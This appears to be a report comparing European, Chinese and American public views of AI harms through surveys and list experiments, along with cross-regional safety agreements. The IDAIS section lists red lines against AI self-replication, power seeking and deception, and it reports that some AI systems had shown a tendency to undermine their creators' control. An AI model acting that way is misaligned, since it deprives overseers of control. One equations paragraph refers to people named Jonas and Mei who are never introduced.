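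### Dignity in European, Chinese and American texts

Some of the harms people fear from AI are hard to describe as injuries. Suppose software rejects a jobseeker because of her facial expression. She may be no worse off than if a tired recruiter had rejected her, but she may still feel that the company treated her as an object, which European lawyers would call a question of dignity.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights begins with the sentence "Human dignity is inviolable", and Germany's constitution opens in almost the same words. Dignity is a right in itself under the Charter and, according to its official explanations, the basis of the other rights. The Charter also gives workers a right to conditions that respect their health, safety and dignity.

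In the AI Act, dignity appears mainly in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but do not create duties on their own. According to one recital, social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour or character, may violate the right to dignity. The corresponding article bans certain forms of social scoring without mentioning dignity. The Act also bans software that infers emotions at work and at school, except for medical or safety reasons, so the jobseeker's complaint could succeed even if the software were accurate.

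Chinese texts also refer to dignity. The *Beijing AI Principles*, which Huang Tiejun's academy and its partners issued in 2019, call for respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. In 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidance on ethics in science and technology. Under a heading about the right to life, it calls for researchers to respect 人格尊严 (*renge zunyan*, "personal dignity") and privacy.

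Article 38 of China's constitution, adopted in 1982 after the public humiliations of the Cultural Revolution, declares *renge zunyan* (personal dignity) inviolable and forbids insult, libel and false accusation. Dignity in this sense is close to honour and reputation, and the usual offender is another person or a company. For example, the Beijing Internet Court ruled against an app that let users turn a real celebrity into an AI companion, treating this as a matter of his personal dignity as well as his name and image. China's Supreme People's Court published the case as a model in 2022.

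A European court might well have reached the same result. The two traditions differ more in how they limit the state. A European can invoke the Charter against a public authority that applies EU law, whereas Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating the constitution. Someone who reads "respect for human dignity" in both a European and a Chinese document on AI could therefore wrongly conclude that the two governments had accepted the same limits on their power.

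The American constitution never mentions dignity. Judges have invoked it, for example in cases about cruel punishment and same-sex marriage, but American documents on AI usually refer to rights, safety, privacy and liability. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. The last, the chance to deal with a person instead of a machine, covers some of what Europeans mean by dignity.

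Americans also seem to worry about dignity, even when they don't use the word. When Engagious argued that AI is "dehumanizing" instead of that it makes people "dumber", the message scored much better, slightly more so among liberals. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people who worried about jobs often talked about respect and about being replaceable. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that American unemployment was only 4.2% at the time, and infer that people fear losing their worth as well as their income.

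People can therefore use the same word for different concerns, or different words for the same concern. The Charter is not evidence that ordinary Germans think about dignity more than Americans do, and the 2022 guidance is not evidence of what ordinary Chinese people think. A survey could compare their views by describing cases, such as the jobseeker's, and asking people in each country whether someone had done wrong and why.

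### What happens when people rate or rank the harms

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of 47 countries, comes closest to a ranking of harms that includes China. In late 2024 and early 2025, respondents said how concerned they were about 13 possible harms of AI. Its figures count everyone who was concerned at least "to a moderate extent". This table gives the overall shares for some of the countries.

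| Country | Concerned about AI's negative outcomes (%) |
|---|---|
| Greece | 87 |
| Netherlands | 85 |
| Canada | 79 |
| Germany | 79 |
| United States | 75 |
| China | 67 |

China has the lowest share of all 47 countries, but it is only eight points below the United States. The same survey found a 34-point gap between them on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), a summary of the Chinese results, reports that 10% of Chinese respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits. *State of AI in America* (Shein, 2025) puts the American figure at 45%. Most people in both countries are concerned about AI's harms, and the two countries differ mainly on whether the benefits outweigh them.

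Shein describes the 75% of Americans as "deeply concerned", which overstates the result, since moderate concern was enough to be counted.

In all the European and North American countries surveyed, the top concern was either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, such as no longer being able to speak to a person when something goes wrong. Job loss came first or tied for first in China and four other countries (Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa). Bias or environmental damage came last in every country.

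Other surveys make job loss look like a typically American fear. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked 330 people, chosen to match the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political views, to describe their fears in their own words. They mentioned job loss more than twice as often as any other fear. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and Coinlive reports that job loss was again the most common fear. The next table compares the results.

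| Survey | Who answered | Task | Leading harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 47 countries | Rate 13 harms | Cybersecurity 85%, loss of human contact 83% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | China | Rate 13 harms | Job loss first or joint first |
| *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* | United States | Describe fears | Fewer jobs (144 mentions), irresponsible use (66), misinformation (55) |
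| Anthropic, in Coinlive | United States | Name fears | Job loss 64%, cognitive dependency 56%, misinformation 52% |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | United States | Pick the most compelling message | Jobs, then children |

The method probably explains much of the contradiction. The Melbourne team asked about specific applications of AI, such as its use in health care, and few people expect a diagnostic tool to cause widespread job losses. More people may think of jobs when asked about AI in general. Ratings also let people express concern about everything, so the differences between the top concerns are small. Globally, job loss scored 80%, only five points below cybersecurity.

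Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 71% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Europeans seem less pessimistic. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, although 84% said the technology needed careful management.

The Chinese result is surprising because a Shanghai professor told The New York Times in March 2026 that unemployment and inequality still felt remote to people in China (quoted in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers*, 2026). Both could be true, because China's overall level of concern is the lowest in the survey, and job loss can top a list on which every item causes only moderate concern.

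Surveys on privacy contradict another common belief, that Chinese people care little about their data. In a survey by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research, 76.3% of 8,000 respondents saw certain forms of AI as a threat to their privacy (Soo, 2018, *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*). That was long before ChatGPT, but when Corvino and Li surveyed students in Beijing in 2024, the students put surveillance and loss of privacy first among AI's risks.

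Westerners say they care about privacy when asked. KPMG (2025) reports that 86% of Canadians were concerned about losing privacy or intellectual property. But the 330 Americans who described their own fears mentioned privacy only 17 times, compared with 144 times for jobs. Privacy was also not among the three most common fears in Anthropic's survey, yet LeoDex's *64% of Americans Fear AI Job Loss, Only 15% Trust AI Companies* reports that respondents wanted regulation to prioritize privacy, child safety and corporate liability. They may think laws can protect their data but not their jobs.

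The Melbourne survey's list of 13 harms doesn't include extinction or loss of control, so we can't tell where Chinese or European respondents would have placed them. Among Americans who described their fears in their own words, "AI becoming uncontrollable" was the fourth most common, with 49 mentions, about a third as many as jobs. Researchers in the University College London survey also named existential risk as their greatest worry much less often than misuse or misinformation.

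The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) compares AI with dangers such as war and climate change. In November 2025 its pollsters surveyed roughly 1,000 people in each of 11 countries, including China, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, on 32 risks to their country. "Autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" had risen 12 places since 2021 in the combined ranking for the G7 countries, and five places in the ranking that combines China with Brazil, India and South Africa.

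The index is a poor guide to fear because it adds up five scores: the overall risk, its severity, how soon it might happen, whether it is growing and how badly prepared the country is. If two countries both rate AI at 6 out of 10 on the first four, but one rates its own preparedness at 8 and the other at 3, their index scores are 52 and 62 out of 100. A public that trusts its government to cope will therefore appear to see a smaller danger even if it expects the same harm. The Munich Security Conference also advises caution with the Chinese answers because respondents may have censored themselves.

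## Why the answers differ: culture, economic experience, public debate or measurement

Self-censorship might explain why Chinese respondents sound calmer about AI than Americans, but it can't explain why Germans also sound calmer. Trust in government probably accounts for less than half of the gap in nervousness between China and the United States. The remaining possible explanations are culture, economic experience, what people hear about AI, and weaknesses in the surveys.

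In the 2026 Ipsos figures, Americans are much more nervous about AI products (64%) than Germans (41%) or the Chinese (40%). The Chinese are much more excited (83%) than Germans (37%) or Americans (33%). These two differences could have a single cause or two unrelated ones.

### Frankenstein and the unity of heaven and humanity

Many Western stories about robots share the plot of Mary Shelley's 1818 novel Frankenstein, in which a man makes a living creature that turns against him. Liang Fang, who heads AI safety work at the Beijing consultancy Concordia, told The New York Times that Chinese culture instead stresses the "unity of heaven and humanity". In Minval's summary of her argument, people are part of nature and everything, including AI, comes from nature, so technology is a companion. If she is right, Chinese and Western people would tend to disagree about AI before they knew anything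 about a particular system.

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea from cultural psychology. The theory is that European Americans tend to see themselves as separate from their surroundings and in charge of them, so they want to control AI. Chinese people, it holds, tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings, so they want a relationship with AI. The researchers compared groups in surveys, which is not strictly an experiment because people can't be assigned to a culture at random.

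In the main study, 348 people each read about one of six imaginary systems, such as one that manages a home or protects wildlife, and described their ideal version of it. For some features they had to choose between two options. The last three rows of the table show the percentage who chose the option listed.

| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
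| Importance of controlling AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to AI (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI should have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI should have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| AI should deal with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

When they gave the answers in the last row, respondents were imagining an ideal AI, which presumably means one that works well. Someone can want such a system to have autonomy and still fear losing control of a real one.

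The evidence is also weakest on control. Differences between the three groups account for only 5% of the variation in answers about control, compared with 17% for connection. The Chinese respondents rated control at 3.72 out of 5, so they still thought it mattered.

The African American results are perhaps the most useful, because African and European Americans live under the same government and can read the same newspapers. National politics therefore can't easily explain why African Americans wanted more connection with AI. Income or other differences between the groups might explain it, although the result held after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The Chinese respondents were harder to compare with the others because they were nine years younger than the European Americans on average, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European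 Americans. Ge and colleagues warn that other differences they did not measure could explain the results.

Chinese tradition also contains differing views of machines. Big Think (2025), in an extract from a book on AI in China, points out that the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, warns against "clever machines". If surveys had found that Chinese people feared AI, a commentator could have quoted that line to explain why. Logogram notes that Chinese AI researchers have also read the science fiction and heard the predictions of doom. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers educated in Asia gave extinction a higher median probability than those educated in the West.

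Old traditions also can't explain quick changes. The share of Chinese respondents who are nervous about AI products rose from 30% to 40% between 2021 and 2026, and the French share rose by 20 points in about 18 months. Culture could still influence how people react to news, but something else must have changed.

A much larger study suggests that values in general have a modest effect on opinions of AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. It sorted respondents into eleven groups with similar values and social positions, without using their opinions of AI. Between 49% and 62% of each group viewed AI favourably, and most of the disagreement was within groups. The groups include people from different countries, so national culture might matter in ways they do not capture.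 But the 13-point range is small beside the 47-point gap between China and the United States on whether AI products do more good than harm.

Optimism about science and technology in general was the best predictor of a favourable view, and was among the leading predictors in every country. That optimism itself still needs explaining, because people may be optimistic about science for cultural reasons or because science has made them richer.

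### Seventy-one futures in Germany and China

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 52 people from Germany and 60 from China about things AI might do within ten years, such as landing aircraft or teaching students. Each person was shown 15 of these, drawn at random from a list of 71. They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it was overall, on scales from −100% to +100%.

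On average, the Chinese respondents saw less risk than the Germans (4% against 18%) and more benefit (22% against 7%), and their overall judgement was more favourable (+20% against −12%). The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the futures were.

To see how risk and benefit combine into an overall judgement, Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation for each country. With the scales running from −1 to +1, and without a term that was not statistically significant, the equations are:

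Germany: value = −0.103 − 0.337 × risk + 0.715 × benefit

China: value = +0.103 − 0.463 × risk + 0.484 × benefit

Suppose a person in Germany and a person in China both rate the risk of an AI system that decides who gets a loan at 0.4 and its benefit at 0.2. The German equation gives −0.103 − 0.135 + 0.143, or about −0.09, which means the German is mildly against the system. The Chinese equation gives 0.103 − 0.185 + 0.097, or about +0.01, so the Chinese person is very slightly in favour.

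If both thought the benefit was 0.8, Jonas would be at 0.33 and Mei at 0.31, so he would like it at least as much as she does. The equations describe average ratings of the 71 futures, not how individuals decide, so Jonas and Mei only illustrate the arithmetic.

Risk has more weight in the Chinese equation than in the German one, which would contradict the idea that Chinese people simply ignore the dangers, but the difference (0.126) is about as large as its standard error (0.12) and could easily be chance. The difference in starting points, −0.103 against +0.103, is more than five times its standard error and much harder to attribute to chance.

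The equations also show how much of the disagreement comes from seeing different risks and benefits. If the Germans had seen the same average risk and benefit as the Chinese, their equation would put their overall judgement at about +4%, closing roughly half of the gap. Most of the other half comes from the equations' different starting points, meaning the Chinese respondents liked the futures for some reason that their ratings of risk and benefit don't capture. Brauner and colleagues suggest trust in the government, but a habit of giving more favourable ratings would produce the same pattern.

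These results come from 112 people whom the researchers found through their own social networks. One Chinese graduate student passed the questionnaire to friends, colleagues and relatives. Each person rated 15 of the 71 futures, so each future had ratings from only about 13 of the 60 Chinese respondents and 11 Germans. The small numbers matter most for the future closest to AI safety, in which people can no longer control AI. The Germans put its risk at +70% and the Chinese at +7%, which would be a remarkable difference if it were reliable. But the Germans rated AI that increases social justice as even riskier, at +83%. With about a dozen ratings, two or three people who misread a question can produce a result like that. The study can suggest ideas for a larger one, but it can't show what Germans or Chinese people in general think, let alone that culture explains the difference.

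Brauner and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Sindermann and others, in which Chinese respondents were more accepting of AI than Germans but no less afraid of it. Ipsos found the same pattern with much larger samples.

### When new machines brought better lives

People who have seen new technology arrive together with higher wages have good reason to expect the same from AI. In the Pearl River Delta in southern China, output grew almost eightfold from 1991 to 2001 while the population rose from 20 to 43 million, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. Output per person therefore more than tripled. Hong Kong investors set up over 65,000 factories there, and many families got their first computer. An American who lost a factory job in the same decade, perhaps to one of those factories, would have less reason to expect AI to bring higher wages.

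Chinese people may also benefit more from AI now. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), which New Savanna quotes at length, reports that most leading Chinese models are free and that companies have given away money and luxury cars to win users. Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, also points to job prospects in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (2026). In a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people, the share concerned about AI displacing workers fell from 60.5% to 39.4% in a year. In the Harvard Youth Poll, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said AI threatened their job prospects. The surveys asked different questions and covered different age groups, but the contrast fits this explanation.

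The current job market gives young Chinese people little reason for optimism. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) puts their unemployment rate at 18.9%. It describes ten professionals in their twenties who met near Hangzhou so that one of them could teach the rest to build apps with AI, starting with how to get around OpenAI's block on Chinese users. They were keen, but many people like them can barely pay the rent. Some may be learning AI because they fear what will happen if they don't, and an Ipsos survey would probably still record them as excited. If economic experience explains Chinese optimism about AI, the memory of growth is a more likely reason than confidence about the next job.

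Surveys in other Asian countries help test whether economic experience shapes attitudes to AI. South Korea went from poverty to wealth within a lifetime, and in 2025 only 16% of South Koreans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share among 25 countries. India is growing fast, and 77% of Indians are excited about AI products. An earlier eight-country survey of over 10,000 people by Kelley and others, which Brauner and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern. People in India, Brazil and Nigeria were mostly excited, and people in the United States, Canada and Australia were mostly worried, while South Koreans stood out for calling AI useful.

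But Indians are also about as nervous as Americans (63%). And the Japanese, after three decades of slow growth, were the least nervous of 30 publics in the 2025 Ipsos survey, though only 46% were excited. Growth therefore seems to go with excitement but not with calm. Japan also poses a problem for the cultural explanation. It shares much of China's religious and philosophical heritage, which might help explain why the Japanese are calm, but not why they are so much less excited about AI than the Chinese.

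Comparing regions inside China would be a better test. In the 1990s, while the Pearl River Delta boomed, state factories in the north-east laid off millions of workers. People in both places have the same government and much of the same national news. If economic experience matters most, opinions of AI should be clearly worse in the north-east.

### Who gives the warnings, and who hears them

Americans and Chinese people may disagree about AI partly because they hear about different kinds of AI. In *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, McGee contrasts American executives, who say they are building machines that will master every human subject, with Chinese companies that use AI to guide robot arms and find defects on production lines. Someone who believed both groups would reasonably worry more about the American plans. American companies and their employees also issue many of the best-known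 warnings. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Mint that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of studying AI's effects on society, so they may have fewer alarming findings to publish.

The Chinese government promotes AI heavily. Its "AI+" plan aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the article that New Savanna quotes. The same article says that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. Removing such posts keeps people from learning about accidents that could worry them. The article also says that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

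Chinese censors seem to be less strict about warnings of human extinction. In September 2026 a state newspaper reported the American warnings at face value, according to Cowhig's translation. A few days later Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post about life with superhuman AI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that he broke off while describing a communist future because he feared the post would not pass the censors. But he went on to describe a future where a few companies control most resources, and wrote that the race between companies left him no choice but to help make his own skills worthless. The post stayed online, and a state-owned news outlet covered it sympathetically.

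Many of Liu's readers dismissed the risks Anthropic's chief executive talks about, which suggests that people's reactions to a warning depend partly on who gives it. Chinese readers can find out that AI might kill everyone, but they mostly hear it from foreign companies that also want to keep advanced chips out of China, and many take it for a business tactic.

Brauner and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Cui and Wu in which Chinese people who followed the media more saw more benefits in AI, but neither more nor less risk. That would fit China's unusually high excitement about AI and ordinary level of nervousness. The link between media use and perceived benefits was weaker among people for whom AI mattered personally. It is only a correlation, and people who already like AI may read more about it, so the study doesn't show that news coverage changes people's minds.

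In *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, suggests that the reasons are practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change, but does not list state control of the news among them.

### Young panels, exam answers and a missing overtone

Online samples in China tend to be young, urban and educated. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a study of four countries, 67% of the Chinese respondents were under 35, compared with 30% of the Americans. Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, writes in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China, and Why It Matters* (2025) that Chinese online panels often contain too many Communist Party members, and that some participants are practically professional survey takers. Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample entirely, and Truex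 has never seen a survey that adequately represents Tibetans or Uyghurs.

Translation could also matter. In Urbanomic's *China AI* (2023), Shuang Frost translates the Chinese term for AI, 人工智能 (*rengong zhineng*), as "human-made intelligence" and argues that it lacks the English word "artificial"'s connotations of something fake or alien to humanity. Chinese respondents may therefore be reacting to a friendlier name. But Chinese borrowed the term from Japanese, and people in Japan are not especially excited about AI. Germans are as calm about AI as the Chinese, even though the German term, *künstliche Intelligenz*, has the same connotations as the English.

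A tendency to agree with any statement can't explain Chinese calm about AI, but a tendency to give the expected answer might. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who has found that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey like an exam and try to guess the standard answer. For AI, the standard answer is that it is a great opportunity which the state must keep under control. The students in Beijing said something very close to this, with 80% expecting more good than harm and 85% wanting government regulation. They may have meant it, but students trying to guess the standard answer would have responded the same way.

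### How a list experiment works

Fear is a stronger reason to hide an opinion than wanting to give the right answer. Political scientists try to measure the effect of fear with list experiments, which ask people how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones, so they can count a sensitive opinion without revealing that they hold it.

Suppose a team wants to know how many people agree with the statement "I am afraid of how the government will use AI". It recruits 2,000 people and divides them at random into two groups of 1,000. One group sees three harmless statements:

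- I like spicy food.
- I would rather live by the sea than in the mountains.
- I enjoy watching football.

Each person says how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones. The average is 1.30 in the group that sees three statements and 1.65 in the group that sees the same three plus the one about the government.

Because the groups were random, the harmless statements should be about equally popular in both, so the extra 0.35 must come from the fourth statement. Each person who agrees with it adds one to their count, so an average increase of 0.35 means that 35% agree. If only 12% admit this fear when asked directly, the team concludes that 23% of people are hiding it.

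An answer of "two" doesn't reveal which statements a person agrees with, but "four" reveals that they agree with all of them, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would agree with in full. This privacy makes the result less precise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.64/1,000 + 0.64/1,000), or about seven percentage points. A direct question to all 2,000 people would have a margin of less than two points.

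### What list experiments have found in China

Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, ran list experiments online in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each time. Around 95% said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but the estimate from the lists was 65% to 70%. Between 85% and 89% said directly that China's system of government is the best, compared with just over 50% in the lists. On average, people overstated their support by 28.5 points. An earlier online study, Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, estimated the effect at 16 to 22 points.

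Other researchers found much less concealment. Carter and colleagues cite a list experiment by Wenfang Tang, part of a face-to-face survey, that found none. They object that some of Tang's harmless statements were about facts other people could check, such as attending a sports match every week, and that respondents in such interviews sometimes count on their fingers in front of the interviewer.

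Research in Russia raises a more serious doubt about the large estimates. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, found that Vladimir Putin's support in 2020 and 2021 was 9 to 23 points lower when measured with lists than with direct questions. They then tried the same method on Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, whom Russians have no reason to fear discussing. His support was 56% with a direct question and 34% with a list. People probably undercount when a list gets longer, whatever is on it. In 2022, with lists of statements instead of politicians' names, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

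Carter and colleagues also used lists of statements, and their average gap of 28.5 points is slightly smaller than the one for Castro, so undercounting could account for much of it. However, few people said directly that fear of the consequences kept them from protesting, while the share estimated from the lists was nearly 40%. Undercounting would have made that estimate too low, so at least some of the fear must be real.

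Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang (2018), in *Who is afraid of the Chinese state?*, tested for fear in another way, by reminding people of the state and then having them judge something unrelated on television. Fear of the state should have made those judgements more negative, but the feelings that carried over were positive. In *Support for government in China*, Hickel argues that Chinese people mostly answer honestly, and also cites a study in which people who were told that their interviewer had links to the party did not report more trust than others. Carter and colleagues reply that, where the state watches what people do online, such methods offer less anonymity than a list experiment.

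Truex seems right to think that surveys almost certainly overstate support for the party, that this support is still broad, and that nobody yet has a good national sample with a valid method.

None of these experiments was about AI. In the extreme case that Chinese people hide their doubts about AI products as much as Carter and colleagues think they hide doubts about the party, the true share who are excited would fall by 28.5 points to about 55%, still well above the American 33%. The share who are nervous would rise by 28.5 points to about 69%, above the American figure. Self-censorship could therefore in principle produce the whole gap in nervousness, but not the whole gap in excitement. In practice, saying that a translation app makes you nervous is far less risky than criticising Xi, and 79% of Chinese respondents in the same Ipsos survey were willing to say that they do not always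 trust AI tools.

### Why Germans are calmer than Americans

Germany is a useful test because several explanations that work for China fail there. Self-censorship is one, and the contrast between Frankenstein and heavenly harmony is another, since Germans grow up with much the same stories as Americans. Ge and colleagues cite a study in which Germans and Americans had a similar, human-centred view of a robot's mind, unlike Koreans and Japanese. On that evidence Germans should be about as nervous as Americans, but they are 23 points less so. A narrower cultural difference may exist between the two countries, but the research on independent and connected selves doesn't identify one.

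Neither economic growth nor use of AI explains why Americans are more worried about AI than Germans, since both would predict the opposite. The German economy shrank in 2023 and 2024 while the American one grew. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans and found that Americans used AI more. The Americans also showed stronger support for every safeguard in the survey, including limits on harmful answers.

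Economic security might explain more of the difference in attitudes than economic growth does. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies, found that Danes were satisfied with their jobs and the least afraid of losing them to AI. Their expectations of AI's economic impact were net positive by 24 points. In Britain, views of AI's effect on jobs were net negative by 36 points, and only 14% thought its economic effects would benefit ordinary citizens. German workers are harder to dismiss than American workers and keep their health insurance if they lose their jobs, so they may have less to fear. But Canadians also keep their health care, and they are as nervous about AI as Americans are.

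Public debate fits the evidence best. The companies that build the most powerful models work in English, as do most of the insiders who say these models could kill everyone. The Irish share a language and much of their news with Britain and America, and in 2025 they were exactly as nervous about AI as Americans. A less intense debate in Germany would also explain why at least 22% of Germans say AI products make them neither excited nor nervous. When the warnings became world news in September 2026, majorities in France and Germany, as well as the United States, told Politico's pollsters they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

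There are two good objections to the idea that public debate explains the differences. Thais are nearly as nervous about AI as Americans, though few of them follow the news in English. And in Pew's data, Germans who have heard a lot about AI are less concerned than those who have heard little, whereas an alarming debate should make them more concerned. Perhaps people who like technology hear more about it, or what Germans hear is less alarming. Brauner and colleagues cite research that German media concentrate on privacy, fakes and effects on daily life.

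On this evidence, public debate is the most plausible reason why Americans are more nervous about AI than Germans and the Chinese, though self-censorship in China may widen the measured gap with that country. Decades of economic growth and a government that promotes AI are more plausible reasons than public debate for why the Chinese are so excited about it. Unrepresentative survey panels and respondents who give the answer they think is correct probably also add some points to the Chinese excitement figure.

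Canada could provide a sharper test of whether the public debate matters most. People in Quebec have the same federal government as other Canadians and a similar economy, but most of them get their news in French. If the debate is the main influence, the share of people who are nervous about AI should be lower in Quebec than in Ontario, and closer to the 49% that Ipsos found in France than to the Canadian average of 67%.

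## What researchers and governments have agreed on across regions

Scientists and governments from China, Europe and North America have signed several texts on AI safety together since 2023. Any party could have refused wording it found unacceptable, so the texts show at least what signatories from all three regions could accept, though not how much any of them wanted it.

### The Bletchley Declaration

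In November 2023, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced on the opening day that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed on a declaration about "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced general-purpose models.

The governments recognised that people could deliberately misuse such models and that developers could have trouble controlling them. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade, a British trade body. They agreed to build a shared body of scientific evidence and to work together on policy, while accepting that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

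Under that clause, one government could license every large model while another asked companies for voluntary reports, and both would comply. The declaration doesn't mention extinction and creates no legal duties, but it shows that all three regions accepted loss of control as a subject for diplomacy. DigiChina's *Forum* discusses Xi Jinping's first known mention of the risk, which came more than two years later, in July 2026.

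The summit also led to the international report by Bengio and colleagues. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. Independent experts wrote the report and had full control over its contents, so governments could support it without endorsing any particular finding.

Political interest in extreme risks soon weakened in Europe. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that delegates at the Paris summit in February 2025 heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. People who wanted to present company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city.

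### Five red lines

Scientists have gone further than governments. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Participants have met near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and issued a joint statement each time.

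The Beijing statement of March 2024 is the most specific. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signatories, who included the four founders as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which created TikTok, also signed. Few signatories worked in Europe, and most of those were at Oxford.

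In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they set five limits on AI systems:

| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention |
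| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross another red line |

Two governments could easily disagree about what counts as "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". It is easier to test whether a model copies itself without permission, because engineers could put it on an isolated network with an empty second computer and see what it does.

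Compliance with the red line on self-improvement is harder to judge. Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (now Z.AI), had already signed the Venice statement, which refers back to these red lines, when he told employees in July 2026 that the company would work on AI that improves itself. This plan would not necessarily break the rule, which allows self-improvement with human approval and assistance. But the signatories did not say whether a single approval at the start of a project would cover thousands of changes that a system later makes by itself, an ambiguity that American companies could also exploit.

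To enforce the limits, the signatories also proposed that governments register the largest models and training runs, and that developers show their systems would not cross a red line. International auditors would check each country's rules, and companies from countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. China and the United States would both have to accept foreign auditors, which neither has agreed to do.

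Participants at the first meeting also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

In Venice in September 2024, the group called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed agreements that would let countries coordinate if an AI system became dangerous. The signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

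The London statement of April 2026 never uses the word "existential", whereas the Beijing statement had opened with "catastrophic or even existential risks". The London signatories warned that within a year, criminals and other non-state actors with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage. They expected biological misuse to follow, and near the end of the statement they mentioned loss of control among later risks. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

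The scientists may still have been worried about loss of control, which had been their main subject nine months earlier. They may have thought cyberattacks were more urgent, or easier to discuss with governments, because Chinese and American officials can both condemn attacks by criminals without losing anything.

The statements are good evidence that senior scientists in China and the West can agree on detailed limits, but they are poor evidence of what most researchers think, because people who thought the risks were exaggerated had little reason to attend or sign. In the University College London survey, only 3% to 8% of AI researchers named something like extinction as their greatest worry.

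### Research that competitors can share

A larger and more varied group of researchers and officials met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on which safety research matters most. The first Singapore Consensus, which came out of that meeting, sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release. A second meeting in May 2026 added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

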